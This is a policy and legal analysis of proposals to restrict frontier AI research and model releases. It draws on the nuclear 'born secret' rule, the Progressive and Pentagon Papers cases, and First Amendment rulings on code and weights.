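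Still, in this model a publication ban does little to slow the discovery of new methods. It leaves the number of researchers and chips unchanged, and slows discovery only by making each researcher less productive without other people's papers. That may not be much of a handicap for staff at a large laboratory with its own internal library of results.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

When training becomes more efficient, people with few chips can do things that once needed many. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, because both chips and algorithms improved. But they also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvement lets everyone get more from the budget they already have. A company with a thousand times as many chips as a university can use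 the new method to train a stronger model while the university catches up with the company's old one.

Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some dangerous ability. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to build one first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual can, the large investor has a considerably better model. The researchers infer that overseeing the biggest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that those developers might use their lead for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

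Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen the point about leaders, because methods that work better at scale favour whoever can train at scale. But a lead is useful for safety only where defence can keep up. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it can in parts of biology, where even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Specialised models can also be small. Pilz and colleagues give a figure of 10^20 FLOP for AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, so it would fall well below any threshold in the MIRI drafts.

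That analysis assumes that large investors are free to use their chips, which a halt agreement would restrict. If nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, a company with 100,000 chips can't use a better method to build a much larger model than a smaller company legally could. Developers below the cap still gain access to new capabilities as methods improve, so the leaders' advantage shrinks. Efficiency gains therefore favour small developers more than they do today, and a leader that obeys the cap has fewer ways to stay ahead of someone who trains in secret.

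A publication ban alone, with no cap and no limit on research, would widen the gap between laboratories and outsiders. Laboratories would keep the benefits of their own discoveries, while outsiders would get none until the ideas leaked. A government worried about terrorists or small criminal groups might accept that. MIRI worries chiefly about the leading laboratories, so in its view the ban would restrict everyone except the most dangerous actors.

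A rival proposal, Plan A, would allow publication. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, developers could safely publish their algorithmic progress under this plan because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. Controlled projects would have to advance quickly enough to stay ahead of what unmonitored chips could do. The poster considered Anthropic's disclosure about 10^26 FLOP very bad news for the plan because it suggested that dangerous training runs were smaller than people had assumed. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered most, not all, of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones could have used more.

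If monitoring works, the arithmetic is less alarming than the post. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that the MIRI drafts leave unmonitored, would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Finishing in one year would require methods 200 times as efficient, which are 4.8 years away if efficiency triples each year and three years away if it grows sixfold. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips could already perform that much computation in two years. By these estimates, governments could tolerate open publication for a few years if they were confident of finding clusters of that size, and for much less time if they weren't.

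## How does the "born secret" rule for nuclear information work?

MIRI's drafters took their main precedent for restricting research from American nuclear law. In 1946 Congress made most knowledge about atomic energy secret, no matter who discovered it, and the rule is still in force. It has affected several private companies and inventors, so there is some record of how it applies to people who never worked for the government.

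### From free publication to a blanket rule

Even the existence of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, was secret. The bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was at first far less restrictive. Senator Brien McMahon's draft of December 1945 favoured free publication of "basic scientific" information and would have let a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical" information, meaning the methods for putting the science to use.

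Four months of hearings changed that, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, warned senators that the Espionage Act did not stop people from sharing militarily valuable information they had discovered privately. The line between science and technique also looked unworkable, and one witness told senators that the two ran together "in indescribable confusion" (Quist, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*). MIRI's drafters face the same difficulty when they try to exempt specific applications of AI from their research limits.

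Congress gave up on the distinction. It renamed the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" "Control of Information" and created a legal category called Restricted Data. The current definition, from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium (uranium with a raised share of the isotopes that split easily)
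- the use of that material to produce energy

The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category. The definition has no minimum level of importance, so it covers a small improvement in making plutonium as well as the plans for a bomb. MIRI's book draft also sets no minimum, while the later MIRI report departs from the nuclear model.

### Secret without anyone's decision

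Under presidential orders, most American secrets are created when an official judges that disclosing information would harm national security and classifies it. President Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired a property interest in it.

Information that meets the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and officials then decide what to release. Neither Act contains the phrase "born secret" or "born classified". The Commission adopted the idea as a working assumption because Congress had included "all data" on the listed subjects except what the Commission released.

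*Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* (42 U.S.C. 2162) requires the Department of Energy, which inherited the role from the Atomic Energy Commission, to identify data that people can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security" and to keep all Restricted Data under continuous review. The 1946 Act had allowed release only if publication would not "adversely" affect security, a hard test to meet because nearly any nuclear fact might help someone a little. The "undue risk" test lets officials weigh a small danger against a benefit. Once they have declassified a subject, new findings within it are generally unclassified from the start.

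For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Departments of Energy and Defense decide together, and the President settles disputes. Data can also leave the category but remain classified as "Formerly Restricted Data", which soldiers can see with an ordinary military clearance.

The law sets no deadline for lifting these restrictions. A House bill for the 1954 Act would have ended each one after three years unless officials found again that security required it, but Congress left that clause out. The thirty-day limit on MIRI's emergency restrictions is a safeguard the nuclear rule lacks.

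The Commission took over hundreds of thousands of wartime documents in January 1947 and needed more than a year to release a substantial number of them. In August 1948 it released work on mathematics, instruments and much of physics and biology, but kept secret anything involving fission or the heaviest elements. Open research on uranium, plutonium or reactors was still impossible in practice.

The 1954 Act left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged but allowed companies to see some of it if they accepted the government's security rules. President Eisenhower wanted companies to build nuclear power stations, and argued that the old restrictions belonged to a time when only the United States had atomic weapons. In April 1955 the government introduced a permit programme, along with a limited clearance for staff who needed only the less sensitive material. A growing number of private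 engineers then worked with information that was still secret.

### Penalties and intent

To convict someone of disclosing Restricted Data, the government must prove something about their state of mind. As the House committee quoted the law in 1980, a person who disclosed it intending to injure the United States, or to give a foreign nation an advantage, could go to prison for life. The 1954 Act had also allowed the death penalty. A person who only had "reason to believe" the data would be used that way faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The 1954 Act also set a $2,500 fine for people with authorised access who knowingly passed the data to someone without such access, whatever their motive.

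Before any disclosure happens, the government can ask a court for an injunction against anyone about to break the Act, as it did in 1979 when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned an article on the hydrogen bomb.

Energy Department witnesses told the House committee that the law did not forbid merely possessing Restricted Data. They also saw no simple way to make private researchers who had never had access to government secrets submit their work for review.

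### What an outsider must do

A physicist without a clearance who uses only textbooks to work out a cheaper way to enrich uranium commits no crime by having the idea or writing it down. If she publishes it or explains it to a colleague, she risks prosecution under the "reason to believe" standard. Quist thinks an inventor could even lose the right to possess her own work, which is hard to reconcile with what the department's witnesses said about possession.

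Anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy must also tell the government, either by applying for a patent or by reporting it to the Energy Department. The deadline for reporting was six months in 1980. If the inventor applies for a patent, the Patent Office must notify the department, which can then ask for a secrecy order. In 1980 the department was sponsoring 76 secrecy orders on privately owned applications, and such orders had lasted 11 years on average. An inventor could claim compensation, but the board that heard claims under the Atomic Energy Act had considered only 40 since its creation.

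Under regulations issued in 1998, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally determine, in writing, whether privately generated information is Restricted Data. In principle, a physicist's idea is Restricted Data from the moment she has it, but she may not learn that until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs the determination. Outsiders also have trouble knowing in advance what is secret. In 1957 the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon told a congressional committee that only the Atomic Energy Commission's own declassification staff knew for certain what was free to publish.

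### Centrifuges and lasers

The problem of private secrets became pressing in 1960, when several American companies began exploring gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. The Commission feared that centrifuges could produce bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. It could set conditions for companies that wanted its data, but a company relying on its own ideas had no reason to ask for it. In 1961 the Commission therefore extended its permit rules to private centrifuge work, whether or not the company wanted government information.

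The Commission's staff then drafted a general regulation for private Restricted Data, known as Part 26. By 1964 the draft covered information from anyone, including people who had never taken part in government atomic work. Its legal basis was uncertain. Congress had never clearly discussed private discoveries. In 1947 an Attorney General who thought the Act covered them had suggested that Congress add the words "whatever the source or origin", but it never did. A Justice Department lawyer said in 1965 that the department was "not completely satisfied" with the Commission's authority. After several redrafts and a round of critical public comments, the commissioners postponed the regulation in January 1969 and never issued it. Around the same time, the Commission asked four companies with access permits to stop their private centrifuge research, and they did.

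Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the Commission about its research on laser fusion, which uses powerful laser pulses to make light atoms fuse. The company wanted to generate energy, but the research was also relevant to hydrogen bombs, so a private company was again producing information that was secret from birth. The Commission handled such cases with "no-fund contracts", in which a company received no money but let the government control what it disclosed.

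These rules held up a patent application by the physicist Keith Brueckner, of KMS Fusion, for almost ten years. He applied for a patent on fusion fuel pellets in July 1970 and received a secrecy order three months later. The government declassified the application and lifted the order in 1974, but the Patent Office then rejected his claims because it considered the invention useful only in a weapon, and the Act forbids patents on such inventions. The Energy Department supported Brueckner. In June 1980, an appeals court ruled that the invention had other uses and reversed the rejection.

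The 1998 procedure for private information was first used in June 2001, when the Secretary of Energy declared some information about SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers, to be Restricted Data.

The government does not apply the born-secret rule strictly to new enrichment methods. Under its published procedures, researchers may work openly on methods other than centrifuges and gaseous diffusion until the work shows "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of material. This may be the most useful part of the nuclear precedent for AI, where many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A similar rule would leave small-scale work open and restrict a training method once it showed promise at scale. By then, however, its inventors may already have published the idea.

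These controls depended heavily on cooperation. In 1950, the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. By Quist's count, the government has sued a private party for refusing only once, in the *Progressive* case. At the 1980 hearings, Congressman Paul McCloskey suggested that the threat of using the law mattered more than the law itself. The Energy Department's deputy general counsel answered that this "may very well be true".

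### What the secrecy achieved

The senators who wrote the 1946 Act expected secrecy to offer only temporary protection. They acknowledged in their report that other nations "can and will discover" the same science, and said the United States would stay ahead by doing more research.

Some of the secret had leaked before the Act existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists, who had agreed two years earlier to withhold papers on fission, were no longer publishing in the journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme. The historian David Holloway describes their silence as an unintended warning to the Soviets. Soviet spies supplied much more information.

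Scientists abroad could also discover restricted information independently. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) argue that Soviet scientists were bound to realise that a hydrogen bomb might be possible, since it was well known that fusion powers the stars. The four physicists, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory and had advised *The Progressive*, accept that secrecy can slow the spread of weapons. But they think that in the hydrogen bomb's case it mainly kept Americans from debating whether to build one. The Commission's scientific advisers warned against developing the bomb in October 1949, but the public could not read their report until 1974.

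Between 1955 and 1978 the government declassified a great deal of information it had tried to protect, in order to promote nuclear power and cooperate with other countries. Officials had known that civilian reactors could bring a country closer to a bomb, and they relied on inspections to prevent that. Quist concludes that some of the released information helped other countries towards weapons more than anyone had expected. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the concern. Lawyers generally believed that the government could not reclassify data it had released, so in 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict some of it under a new, unclassified label. A 1998 regulation also allowed the department to classify new findings in a subject it had already opened, unless they had spread widely.

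Enforcing the rule in court can also reveal secrets. Prosecutors in the 1951 trial of Ethel and Julius Rosenberg, who were accused of spying for the Soviet Union, had to declassify some Restricted Data to present their case. In the *Progressive* case, the Secretary of Defense stated in a public affidavit that the disputed article was broadly correct, which government weapons experts are normally forbidden to confirm or deny.

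Officials have defended the rule against proposals to narrow it. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar association committee on atomic energy, told Congress that the rule was a result of the fright of 1945. He wanted atomic information "born free", except for weapons information and anything else officials could show to be dangerous. Three years later an expert panel recommended limiting the rule to weapons. The Commission replied that the rule wasn't hindering peaceful uses. In 1980 the Energy Department said the rule was as vital in an age of terrorism as it had been after the war.

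The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993) gave a more modest defence of classification. The study, completed in 1992 after more than 200 interviews, concluded that classification "cannot prevent, but can only delay" the spread of nuclear weapons. It attributed the slow spread mainly to political choices, since several countries that could have built weapons had decided not to. It still rejected declassifying detailed weapon designs, partly for public safety. Many interviewees thought the department classified too much, though they disagreed about what it should release.

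The House committee issued no findings on Restricted Data because the Justice Department had not yet sent it newly released documents from the *Progressive* case. It did find that the system of patent secrecy orders, which overlaps with the nuclear rule, was heavily weighted against private inventors and that their right to compensation was "more illusory than real". No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

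Nobody knows how long the rule delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, because over the same decades governments also guarded nuclear material, offered allies protection and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which relies on inspecting material rather than restricting knowledge. The hydrogen bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets, yet the gap between a country's first atomic test and its first hydrogen test tended to shrink from one country to the next, except in France. Leaks may be part of the reason, but technology was also improving everywhere.

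### Does the precedent fit AI?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), the second of whom also worked on the MIRI drafts, present the Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research. They compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, and note that no terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon. Congress would have to pass a new law to classify AI research this way, because the Act covers only nuclear subjects.

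A stolen bomb design is of little use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that obtaining the material had been harder than building the bomb. Chips, unlike plutonium, are on general sale, and Mark and Scher concede that the barriers to building AI are much lower than the barriers to building nuclear weapons.

Centrifuge research may be a better comparison for AI algorithms than bomb designs. An algorithmic insight lowers the amount of compute a model needs, much as a better centrifuge lowers the cost of bomb material. The Commission treated centrifuge research as especially dangerous because it made this material, the physical bottleneck, easier to produce. By that reasoning, better training methods deserve control more than most knowledge about AI. But even a very good centrifuge needs uranium and a specialised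 factory, whereas a better training method runs on chips that its user may already own.

Restricted Data affected few people outside the government in 1946, because few of them did nuclear work. Its energy clause still caused trouble within a few years, because companies wanted to build power stations and universities wanted to train engineers. Training methods for general-purpose AI have civilian uses from the start, and private investors put more than $100 billion into AI in 2024 alone. A born-secret rule for AI would therefore immediately face the kind of civilian demand that forced Congress to loosen the nuclear rule.

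After World War II, the US government owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country and ran or funded nearly all the research, so almost every nuclear secret originated in a guarded facility. Ideas from outside the government program caused little difficulty until 1960. The Atomic Energy Commission then spent most of a decade failing to agree on a regulation for a handful of companies. By contrast, knowledge of frontier AI training methods originates in private firms in several countries, and much of it is already published. The Commission's director of classification told Congress in 1953 that there was no point in withholding reactor data that other countries had published. By the same reasoning, an American rule for AI would lose much of its force each time a foreign laboratory published a comparable method, and Chinese developers publish many.

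An international agreement could deal with that problem, but it would conflict with another part of the nuclear model. The Act bars officials from sharing Restricted Data with other nations except under special agreements. The Department of Energy found the rule too rigid for arms control and recommended that Congress amend it, partly because foreign inspectors would probably need more access to American sites. The joint inspections in MIRI's later draft would require the United States and China to show each other their best methods.

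The born-secret rule restricts communication, but people with clearances can continue the research. The United States built the hydrogen bomb under it. According to the Energy Department's study, Congress set up the system while the country was trying to keep first its nuclear monopoly and then its lead over the Soviet Union. Mark and Scher likewise argue that classifying AI research would strengthen American competitiveness and keep dangerous methods from malicious users. Those are coherent reasons for secrecy, but a halt agreement requires the research itself to stop.

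The Act therefore supports some parts of MIRI's plan better than others. It shows that Congress can define a secret by subject, cover private inventors and require them to report what they find. It provides no example of a government stopping a whole line of research, including its own, because the research was too dangerous for anyone to do. The closest case is the Commission's request to the four centrifuge companies, but the government kept developing centrifuges itself.

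### When an AI system produces nuclear secrets

The Act may already apply to some AI systems. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a chatbot might communicate Restricted Data by giving a user instructions for a nuclear weapon, even if it had pieced them together from public sources. Their example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976. They write that the government then classified his work. The government made a similar argument about the magazine's article in the *Progressive* case, and the judge accepted that combining scattered facts could reveal something new.

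Intent is the harder question, since the Act does not treat software as having intentions and the developer may not know what its model can produce. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the "reason to believe" standard could still catch developers. The judge in 1979 seemed to treat that standard as met once he found the information dangerous, and AI companies have publicly warned that their models may help people build nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that developers would be liable. Their estimate seems too confident, because it rests on a preliminary ruling that no higher court reviewed and on an analogy that no court has tested.

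If they are right, the law affects open-weight models most. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what users see, so only a forbidden answer would count as Restricted Data. When anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, the weights themselves might count as Restricted Data, and releasing them could break the law. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and help developers test their models before release. Developers would find it hard to run those tests alone because staff without clearances can't reliably tell whether a model's answer is correct, and an official who told them would be disclosing Restricted Data. A few large companies can settle these questions with the government in private, but smaller ones may not know whom to ask.

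This would let the government block the release of some models without a new law, but it would not cover the research behind them. A paper showing how to train a model at a tenth of the cost contains no nuclear data, even if someone later uses the method to build a model that can design a bomb.

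## Would such limits survive in court?

Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI, but the government would then have to enforce it against people determined to publish. Americans have litigated this issue more than anyone else because the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech".

### Orders not to publish

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops speech before publication, and American courts presume that it is unconstitutional. They are more willing to accept punishment after publication, when the public has at least heard the speaker and the government has to prove a crime.

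The leading case concerned the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing them, and the Supreme Court refused. Under the test lawyers usually take from the case, a court can block publication only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which one other justice joined, though Mark and Scher credit them to the Court as a whole. In its own short opinion, the Court held only that the government had a heavy burden and had not met it, so a later court would have some room to reword the test.

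The government would struggle to meet the current standard for a paper on training methods. The paper could lead to harm only if someone read it, obtained chips and data, and trained a model that then caused harm. Such harm would be far from "direct" or "immediate", and nobody can show that it is sure to happen.

Prosecuting the author after publication avoids the presumption against prior restraint, but by then the method is public. Mark and Scher add that the risk of exposing secrets at trial leads officials to deal with many leaks internally.

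### The hydrogen bomb article

The one time the US government went to court to keep a born secret out of print, it won, at least for a while. In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive* asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who had taken a few science courses at university, to write about nuclear secrecy. They wanted to show that the secrecy did little to stop other countries and mainly kept Americans from debating the arms race. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, Morland worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates after six months of reading, interviewing officials and visiting weapons plants and museums.

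One draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to print it and then passed it to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department their final version to check for accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's category of secret nuclear information, and offered to help rewrite those parts. On 7 March 1979 the magazine's lawyer answered that the magazine would publish unless a court intervened, and the government sued the next day.

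In his decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin doubted that Morland's article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get the weapon sooner. Morland's lawyers argued that the information was already public, but Warren could not find some of the article's ideas anywhere else in print. He also thought that selecting and combining scattered facts took a skill that most readers lacked.

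He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical material several years old and no statute had specifically forbidden printing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did forbid disclosing Restricted Data. He also cited a "disparity of risk": wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, which people could later repair, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He offered to appoint five mediators, and when the parties did not agree, he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

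DeVolpi and his three co-authors had reviewed a draft for the magazine. They found that it contained serious technical errors and lacked the dimensions a builder would need, and they thought a country starting from the article would have to spend billions of dollars. Most of them saw no harm in publication, though one worried that it might encourage someone to begin.

The injunction lasted about half a year. That September a small Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government gave up. On 1 October the Seventh Circuit appeals court ended the case with a one-word opinion, "Dismissed", in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

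The ruling doesn't bind other courts. A trial judge's decision isn't binding even on other judges in the same district, this one was preliminary, and no higher court reviewed it. Lawyers can cite it only for its reasoning.

That reasoning would help a government defend an AI rule more than the Pentagon Papers test would. Warren treated the harm as "direct" and "immediate" because the article could help some countries build a bomb sooner, and a paper on cheaper training helps someone build a model sooner. The disparity of risk also applies to AI, since MIRI's drafters fear human extinction.

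But Warren's case concerned a weapon that the United States had first exploded 26 years earlier, and nobody in his courtroom disputed its power. Mark and Scher concede that nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint for a speculative risk, even an existential one. The disparity-of-risk argument also has no obvious limit. If any chance of annihilation outweighs any loss of speech, the government could justify any restraint by alleging a risk of annihilation. Other judges would have good reason to require more than an allegation, and a general ban on publishing better training methods would probably fail in the first contested case.

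The government would have a stronger case for restricting a paper whose content would quickly lead to harm, such as a working attack on widely used encryption. In December 2026 the National Security Agency was already considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research by AI companies, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

### Source code as speech

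Researchers describe training methods in programs as well as in prose and equations, and courts have disagreed about whether a program is speech. The best-known case concerns Daniel Bernstein, who devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper and in two programs written in C, and later restated the programs as English instructions. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, officials said Snuffle was a munition and he needed an export licence for the paper, the programs and the instructions.

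Bernstein sued, and a district judge ruled for him in 1996 and again in 1997, after President Clinton had moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, since a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it into machine instructions, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine without informing anyone. The majority replied that if a little "direct functionality" were enough to remove First Amendment protection, officials could one day censor spoken commands to a computer.

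They then found three faults in the licensing rules. Officials decided each application by asking whether the export suited national security and foreign policy, which left them almost unlimited discretion. The 90-day limit no longer applied if the agencies referred an application to the President. No court could review a refusal. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film-censorship case, the Supreme Court had held that a licensing scheme for speech needs a short fixed deadline and prompt review by a judge, and that the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof.

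Article VIII of the MIRI drafts has much the same faults: it sets no deadline, no right of appeal and no criterion for a ban. An American law that copied it would be vulnerable even if the judge accepted everything MIRI says about superintelligence. Congress could fix this by adding the missing safeguards, but putting the burden of proof on the government would slow down a body that is meant to act quickly.

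Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, thought the majority had struck down too much. He argued that although people may sometimes use encryption code to express ideas, exporting it is not an activity "commonly associated with expression".

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the majority opinion in September 1999, when most of its active judges voted for a larger panel to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Mark and Scher write instead that the government withdrew the case. The larger panel never ruled, so *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent even in the western states where the Ninth Circuit sits.

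### Algorithms and weights

Mark and Scher conclude from this unsettled law that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but probably not its weights. People write training algorithms, teach them in graduate courses and argue about them. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and a weight file is a set of instructions for a machine, much like object code.

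The government's burden of proof would depend on whether it restricts research papers or model weights. Mark and Scher regard a ban on publishing research as a classic prior restraint, which has to meet the Pentagon Papers test. Requiring developers to get a licence before releasing weights may not restrict speech. If it does, they think a court would treat it as an administrative restraint, which can survive with safeguards like those in *Freedman*. If the rule also depends on what a model can do, not on what it says, the government would only have to show that the rule serves an important interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important enough.

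Their comparison of weights to object code has less legal support than they suggest. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the panel ruled only on source code and left object code undecided. It also asked how people in the field use a program. Interpretability researchers study weights to learn how a model works, so a researcher could argue that publishing an annotated set of weights communicates a finding. That argument might protect a small research model, but it seems much weaker for a commercial release that almost everyone downloads to run.

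The other cases that Mark and Scher cite mostly went the government's way.

| Case | What the software did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Junger v. Daley* (2000) | Encrypted messages | Source code is protected, but courts should consider what it can do |
| *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) | Gave trading advice | The seller had to register with a regulator |
| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) | Unlocked DVDs | A magazine could not post it online |
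| *United States v. Alavi* (2008) | Simulated a nuclear plant | A prosecution for unlicensed export could proceed |
| *Defense Distributed v. State Department* (2015) | Let a 3D printer make a gun | The judge refused to suspend federal limits on posting the files |

In these cases the courts accepted that the government was regulating what a program does, whether or not the program also expressed something. That reasoning fits weights well, since a weight file has its effects only when somebody runs it. The cases also weaken the half of Mark and Scher's claim about algorithms that concerns training code. Training code is a working program whose function is to produce models, and a judge who followed *Corley* might let the government block its release.

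None of the judges approved a ban on explaining how such a program works, though. The MIRI drafts would forbid publishing banned research in any form, including prose with no code. A judge would probably see that as restricting an idea because of its content, which is the strongest reason to think that a ban on releasing weights would be easier to defend in court than a ban on publication.

A weight ban would still face at least one serious First Amendment objection. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, because the model amplifies their own speech and listeners have a right to hear it. A company could argue that a ban on releasing its weights takes away a tool for making protected speech. Safety tests would also examine what a model writes about topics such as biological weapons, so a judge might call them rules about content.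 The government would then have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it seldom manages to do.

Mark and Scher respond by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train listed terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. The decision shows that speculative harm can sometimes justify a restriction on speech. But the Court stressed that the law covered only work done with or for the listed groups and left people free to speak independently. Releasing weights to everyone is more like independent speech, so the precedent applies better to private coaching of a hostile laboratory than to an open release.

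A government may find it legally easier to forbid an experiment than to allow it and suppress the resulting paper. A cap on training runs regulates the use of computers, as a building code regulates construction, and a limit on large experiments might survive in court for the same reason. Universities would contest such a limit, and Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research in general. Courts have barely addressed how far that protection covers running an experiment.

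### Congress, agencies and the calendar

Warren gave weight to Congress's specific ban on what *The Progressive* planned to do. An AI rule would also need a statute because of *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency deciding a question of great economic or political importance must point to clear permission from Congress. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Mark and Scher find no existing law that clearly lets an agency classify AI research or stop the release of weights.

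The law that comes closest to authorizing such limits is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report on their models. It lets the President secure supplies needed for national defence, so it might support reporting duties or priority access to chips. Mark and Scher think that using it to prevent publication would reverse its purpose. No company challenged Biden's order before President Trump revoked it, so no court ruled on even the reporting duty.

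Trump has since also acted without a new statute. He issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, and his administration adopted a framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes as licensing in practice. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If a court decided that releasing a model is speech, unpublished standards would be very hard to defend. But a court would consider the question only if somebody sued, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reasons not to sue.

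If Congress did give an agency the power, the agency would normally have to send a significant draft rule to the White House budget office (OMB) for up to 90 days, take public comments for 30 to 60 days, and return the final version to OMB for up to another 90. These steps could take 210 to 240 days, or 360 if a complicated rule needs a 180-day comment period, not counting the time the agency spends writing the rule and answering comments. A judge could then strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency had not explained it properly.

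An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people, as a licensing agency would, also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 (60 + 4 + 60 + 60 + 4 + 10 + 10 + 60). Their total seems to omit the last 60 days, when OMB reviews the request. Over 268 days, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 2.2 if progress is threefold a year, and by about 3.7 if it is sixfold. The agency would need approval for each new set of questions, not for each model, so the delay would matter most when a new kind of training made the old forms obsolete.

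Congress can exempt an agency from all these steps, and Mark and Scher urge it to. Without an exemption, agencies can still skip public comment on rules that concern military or foreign affairs, or when they have "good cause". Courts accepted a good-cause claim for a rule made after the September 11 attacks to keep people the government considered security risks from holding pilot's licences. A district judge rejected one for the federal mask mandate during the Covid-19 pandemic. A treaty between the United States and China would make the foreign-affairs exemption easier to claim.

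### Powers that already exist

The patent system gives officials one way to stop publication. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publishing it would do harm, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year and officials can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

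The Act covers AI methods as it does any other invention, but only if somebody applies for a patent. A researcher who posts a paper online without applying never comes to the patent office's attention, and a laboratory that keeps its methods as trade secrets gives the office nothing to suppress. A secrecy order can also come too late. Google filed its first patent application on the transformer in May 2017 and posted the paper in June, while the fusion inventor Keith Brueckner received his secrecy order three months after applying.

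Export controls cover telling a foreigner about a controlled technology, even inside the United States. But the Commerce Department's rules exclude information already published. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily share and have not agreed to keep secret. If the department listed a training method as controlled, an engineer might need a licence to explain it privately to a Chinese colleague but could post it publicly online without one.

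The government has sometimes narrowed that exclusion. In the 1990s, the rules at issue in *Bernstein* left printed encryption code alone but required a licence to put the same code on a floppy disk or the internet. Since 2020, the Commerce Department has also controlled the online posting of files that let a machine produce a gun. Model weights resemble those gun files because people can use them without understanding them, so a similar exception for weights looks feasible. An exception for published papers would be a much larger step and would revive the dispute in *Bernstein*, which the government was losing when the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion.

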